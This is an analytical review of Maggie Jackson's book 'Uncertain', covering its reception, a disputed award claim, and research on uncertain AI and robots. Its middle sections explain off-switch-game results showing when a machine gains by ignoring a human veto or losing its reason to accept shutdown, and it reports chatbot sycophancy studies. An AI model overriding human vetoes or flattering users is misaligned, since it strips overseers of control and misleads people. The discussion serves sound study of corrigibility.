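Harkness (2024), who reviewed the book for UnHerd, found its argument "refreshing" but worried about values. Jackson defends tolerance as "a mutual promise to keep learning". Harkness agreed, but asked how anyone who embraces uncertainty completely could argue that the Taliban are wrong to keep girls out of school. A 2016 experiment that Jackson describes in the *Nautilus* excerpt offers a partial answer. Pairs of strangers argued online about subjects such as abortion and gun control, some to win and others to learn from each other. After fifteen minutes, those who had set out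 to learn were more willing to revise their positions but no less confident in their views. So openness need not weaken conviction, but Harkness was asking what justifies a conviction, which a study of people's confidence cannot settle.

People can also use doubt to delay action. Michaels (2020), in *Science for Sale*, describes how makers of tobacco, asbestos and other harmful products fought regulation by disputing the science, which is easier than defending the policy they want. Scientific American raised a similar concern about *The Primacy of Doubt*, another book in praise of uncertainty, because its readers might include people looking for reasons to put off climate policy. Jackson's account suggests the reply that she values doubt because it leads people to investigate, whereas a company that demands ever more proof hopes nobody will reach a conclusion. But the public often cannot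 tell whether someone who says "we don't know yet" is being honest or is paid to say it, and general encouragement to stay unsure may help both.

The strongest objection is that not everyone is in a position to welcome uncertainty. Andrea McDowell, a Goodreads reviewer whose child went about 15 years without a diagnosis for a rare genetic condition, had hoped for a book about not knowing what will happen next. She found Jackson's book was mostly about scientific and business questions, while most people face uncertainty in their jobs, wages and health. Jackson's favourite example is the winter sea off Rhode Island, where she swims almost every morning, but she checks the waves on an app first and can choose not to go in.

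McDowell made an exception for the chapter on poverty, which is the closest thing in the book to a reply. Jackson describes Celeste Kidd's work on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. A child who is used to broken promises has good reason to eat it at once. Jackson also reports that young people from chaotic homes are quick to spot faint signs of anger or deceit. They did especially well on tests of updating working memory after reading an article about how unpredictable the world was becoming. These findings are a fair case against treating poor children as damaged, but they do not show that insecurity is good for them. According to Authorlink's *Uncertain*, the same chapter reports that poverty often has a toxic effect on young minds. Jackson told Simon that an unpredictable upbringing can affect how people feel about uncertainty and that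 she had seen no research on trauma and tolerance of uncertainty. Her advice seems safest for people who can choose how much uncertainty to take on.

### Honours and the National Book Award

*Uncertain* was in its third printing six months after publication, according to VoiceAmerica. Simon & Schuster lists the paperback's publication date as September 1, 2026. Library Journal named the book one of the year's ten best social science books, according to Jackson's biography on Everything Happens. Her publicity also attributes the words "remarkable and persuasive" to the magazine. They do not appear in Gossy's review but may come from elsewhere in the magazine.

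The same biography describes the book as "nominated for a National Book Award", and the New York Society Library and others repeat the phrase. The National Book Foundation, which runs the awards, names a longlist of ten books in each category, then five finalists and a winner. *Uncertain* is not among the ten nonfiction titles in Publishers Weekly's *2023 National Book Award Longlists Announced* (2023), so it cannot have been a finalist. It was also ineligible for the 2024 prizes, which were limited to books published on or after December 1, 2023, according to the rules in Poets & Writers' *National Book Awards*.

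"Nominated" can therefore mean only that Jackson's publisher entered the book. Publishers submitted 638 nonfiction books in 2023, according to Literary Hub's *Here's the longlist for the 2023 National Book Award for Nonfiction* (2023), and the following year's entry fee was $135 a title. Most readers will wrongly take "nominated" to mean that the judges selected the book.

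## How she came to write about AI design, and what she argues

Jackson worried about sociable machines for years before she asked how engineers should build them. In *Distracted*, she counted robots that offer company among the poor substitutes for human attention, and in her preface to the 2018 edition she extended the worry to voice assistants. She wrote that people were beginning to treat AI "less as tools and more as coaches, sages, nursemaids, and confidantes", and were asking Alexa whom to date and what to do next. In her reading list for the New York Society Library, she asked what would happen to people's willingness to attend to one another once they began to "love and obey" such devices.

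Her foreword to *Living with Robots* followed in 2019. By then she was working on *Uncertain*, and her reporting for it led her from how people behave around machines to how engineers design them. In the autumn of 2022 she interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the lead author of a widely used AI textbook. She then spoke to his Berkeley colleague Anca Dragan and visited Dylan Losey's robotics laboratory at Virginia Tech. She describes all three meetings in a May 2024 *Skeptic* essay adapted from the book.

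### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Engineers usually give an AI system an objective, often a score to maximise, and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the "standard model" of AI and says it is a mistake, because people can rarely write down everything they want. Quanta Magazine gives the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which was designed to maximise viewing time and seemed to do so by suggesting increasingly extreme videos.

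Russell's alternative, human-compatible AI, is a machine whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from what people do. He told Jackson that this uncertainty is "permanent", and that people are similar because they are not born with fixed objectives either.

Dragan used two videos to show Jackson the difference this makes. In the first, a robot arm carries a coffee mug high above a table. A graduate student called Ellis, playing someone who fears for his favourite mug, pushes the arm down. It gives way, but returns to its old path when he lets go, because the robot has a fixed objective and treats the push only as a disturbance. In the second video, he pushes once and the arm stays low for the rest of the trip, because this robot uses the push as evidence that its objective was wrong.

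*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) explains the method behind the second robot. The software scores each possible path on a few features, such as its length and the mug's height above the table, and gives each feature a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the software estimates the path the person wants and compares it with the planned one. If the person's path runs closer to the table, the software raises the weight on staying low and plans the route again.

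Jackson calls such robots uncertain, though the term fits this one a little loosely. It kept a single best guess about the weights and revised it, whereas a fully uncertain robot would track how likely each possible set of weights was. That calculation is too slow for a real robot arm. In a simplified simulation, the full calculation did somewhat better than the best-guess method, but both did far better than a robot that learned nothing. Jackson allows for such shortcuts when she writes of "other equivalent mathematical capabilities".

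### Why such a machine might accept a veto

Russell also claims that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a machine is considering an action that would be worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine simply acts, the average result is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4.

Now suppose it first asks the owner, who knows which case holds. She allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so the average becomes

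0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking is worth 2 more, which is the average loss that the veto prevents. A machine certain of the +10 would gain nothing by asking.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that if the person chooses rationally, the machine never does worse by leaving its off switch alone, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Jackson writes that "preliminary studies suggest" such systems will probably be open to shutdown, but she is mainly describing a proof about an idealised person and machine. The proof guarantees its conclusion only when its assumptions hold.

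The most doubtful assumption is that the person chooses well. If the owner in the example gives the wrong answer with probability *e* in either case, asking her is worth 6 − 8*e*. At an error rate of one in four, that equals 4, the same as acting without her, and above that rate the machine does better to ignore her. A confident machine can tolerate much less error. If it estimates a 99 percent chance of the good outcome, it does better not to ask an owner who errs more than about once in 200 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

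The machine's model of what people want can also be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that if programmers make errors when they describe the possible preferences, the machine can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. If a programmer had left the −5 out of the example, the machine would be certain of the +10 and would treat any veto as a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that even when the person is perfectly rational, a machine with information the person lacks sometimes does best by not deferring.

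Russell is a co-author of that last paper, and his group has worked on most of these problems. In the group's paper *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want can do better than one that follows every order. But this advantage depends on the robot's model of what people want. If the model omits something people care about, the robot obeys less than it should, while adding irrelevant factors makes it obey more. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots richer models than they seem to need and, for now, making sure the robots err on the side of obedience.

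They also propose a way to detect a bad model. A robot using one of the learning methods they study should nearly always follow a person's first order. If it refuses, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should become more obedient.

Adding more doubt is only a partial answer, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Russell adds two difficulties in *If We Succeed*. People often act against their preferences, as when someone loses at chess without wanting to, so a machine has to understand how they make mistakes. Their preferences also change, and a machine might steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

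These replies are serious, but they make the design's safety depend on how well the machine models people, which is hard to check. Jackson's essay does not discuss the objections, though it says there is "no easy blueprint" for redesigning AI. Jackson also claims more than the proof shows. She writes in her *Nautilus* article that uncertainty "may save us from AI's potentially existential risks" and that dozens of top laboratories are redesigning AI along these lines. Russell wrote in 2022 that developers still built almost all AI systems on the standard model, so she had found a research movement that the industry had yet to follow.

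### What the user studies found

Jackson reports that people who work with uncertain robots do tasks better and with less time and effort, and that they find the robots more collaborative. At least part of this claim comes from the study by Losey and colleagues, since she quotes one of its participants: "The robot seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about."

Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, pushed a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, held it too high or took it over a laptop. Each participant worked with one version that learned from pushes and another that returned to its original path. With the learning version, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm came closer to the desired behaviour. They rated the learning version 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted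 and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the other version.

These differences are large, but the other robot could not learn at all, so it was easy to beat. The experiment shows the value of learning from corrections more than the value of doubt. To measure success, the researchers also showed participants which path to aim for, so nobody had to teach the robot a preference of their own. Participants found the learning robot no more predictable than the other one, and one participant said that a hard push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

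A second study, with 12 people, showed that a robot can easily learn the wrong thing from a correction. Someone who pushes a cup towards the table may tilt it by accident, and a robot that learns from every change will learn from the tilt too. Losey and colleagues reduced such mistakes by having the robot update only the feature that had changed most. This worked better than learning from every change when the robot had both the height and the angle wrong, but when only the height was wrong, the robot learned it less accurately.

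### Robots that show their doubt

A robot that changes its plans in response to a push needs a way to show people what it has learned. At Virginia Tech, Jackson guided a five-foot robot arm through drawing a line down a table. Soft bands around the arm inflated when the robot was unsure, with separate bands for different aspects of the task, such as the angle of its claw. "You can actually touch the robot's uncertainty," Losey told her. Jackson calls this the "critical complement" to Russell's idea, because it lets people see where the machine needs help.

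In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) tested the bands on people teaching robots by hand. In one study, they trained a robot arm on three household tasks but left out the beginning or end of each. Ten participants had to find the missing part and teach only that. They did this faster with an inflating sleeve around the robot arm than with a percentage on a screen, and the robot's uncertainty fell further. But they were not significantly better at picking out the right part.

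In another study, 12 people guided a robot arm through a mock welding job while watching its height, its angle and its distance from the table's edge. They were quicker with the layout of bands that resembled the one Jackson tried than with the screen, but their demonstrations improved by about the same amount with either. Eight of the 12 liked that layout best.

All these displays showed the robot's doubt, so the studies mainly compare ways of showing it and are weaker evidence that showing doubt is better than hiding it. The welding study included a round without feedback, but everyone did that round first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement.

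Voicing doubt can also change what people think of a robot. Jackson mentions an experiment in which people found a physically present robot more intelligent when it said it was unsure about a moral dilemma. In what appears to be the same experiment, 91 people heard a robot called Pepper give its decision, either in person or on video, and whether it sounded sure or unsure did not affect their own decisions. However, *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot* reports that people who were new to the dilemma blamed an unsure robot more than a sure one, apparently because the unsure robot seemed more human. If customers react the same way, manufacturers will be tempted to hide their robots' uncertainty.

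Julian Hough, a British computer scientist, warned Jackson that the result could be fatal if a robot doesn't express its doubt. He imagines a police robot that is 60 percent confident it has found a suspect, and whose designers programmed it to act at anything above 50 percent. Even if the 60 percent is accurate, four in ten of the people it picks out at that level will be the wrong ones. In Jackson's *Nautilus* version, the robot tells its human partner that it is only 70 percent sure, instead of telling the partner to shoot.

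Hough's police robot is unsure who the man is, while Dragan's coffee robot was unsure what it should be trying to do. Russell points out that AI researchers have dealt with uncertainty about facts since the 1980s, and his proposal is about uncertainty over the objective. Making the police robot unsure of its objective would not by itself reveal the 60 percent to anyone, and revealing it would not change the threshold. Jackson groups both cases under uncertain AI, along with a model from the Quebec institute Mila that suggests many candidate antibiotics instead of one best answer. All three may be good ideas, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

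A machine's display of doubt is useful only if it is accurate. Losey's bands follow a number that the learning software calculates as the arm moves. A chatbot's "I'm not sure" is generated text like the rest of its answer, and may not match how often the chatbot is wrong. Jackson's best examples are robots with a few measurable features, so they are weak evidence about whether language models can express doubt reliably.

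### Automation bias and complacency

An AI's doubt, even when accurate, is useful only if a person acts on it. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer instead of checking it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports a first experiment in which 135 people on a simulated drone mission judged whether a symbol had marked an enemy or an ally. They then heard a robot's opinion and chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible and stressed that the decisions were theirs, and it disagreed with them half the time, regardless of who was right. The researchers interpret their findings as overtrust, which suggests that a general warning is not enough. A robot that gave its confidence case by case, as Hough wants, might do better.

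In an essay written that January for the study *Being Human in 2035*, Jackson (2025) argues that AI may also teach people a narrow way of thinking. AI's founders defined intelligence as achieving goals, she writes, and designed systems to achieve them with as little human interference as possible. She thinks such machines set an example of "snap judgment and single perspectives", and that working with them may make people care even more about results and less about pausing or learning from failure. She also points out that AI summaries on search pages have led fewer people to click through to the results.

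The search example supports the simpler worry that people check less when they get a ready-made answer. It doesn't show that they have absorbed the machine's goal-driven outlook, and Jackson herself says the wider culture was already fixated on speed and returns.

Jackson's remedy for both people and machines is "skillful unsureness". She writes that making AI unsure of its aims would make it "more transparent, honest and interruptible". Russell's argument, if its assumptions hold, supports the claim that such AI would be more interruptible. A machine can be unsure without showing it, so making it transparent and honest takes further work like Losey's.

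A year later, Jackson (2026) named "human complacency" as the biggest danger of the coming years. People naturally want to save effort, she argues, and technology companies remove friction from their products to keep users engaged. She cites research from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon that found that some popular chatbots in 2025 were 50 percent more sycophantic than humans. She also reports that people who consult a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict become more convinced that they are right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet trust the chatbot more than a neutral one. If so, competition for users may worsen the problem, because people prefer the product that misleads them.

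Jackson's other main example is an MIT study led by Nataliya Kosmyna. Jackson writes that students who used chatbots produced similar, middling prose that they didn't really remember or value. This is a good reason not to have a chatbot write an essay one hopes to learn from, but it doesn't show lasting harm to the ability to think. Jackson comes closer to that claim when she adds that frequent AI users often scored lower on tests of critical thinking. That is only a correlation, and people who find such thinking difficult may use AI more.

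She wants people to question what AI tells them rather than give it up, and says that she has nothing against "the wonders of an extended mind". She sees promise in designers who build in friction to slow down snap judgements. She is encouraged that universities are returning to oral and pen-and-paper exams, and sees the popularity of cringe comedy as a sign that people miss awkwardness.

Her evidence for friction in design is one study in which new users preferred a meditation app with compulsory beginner tutorials to one they could start using immediately. This suggests that friction doesn't have to drive customers away. But a tutorial helps beginners as much as it delays them, and people may be less patient with a chatbot that makes them stop and check its answer.
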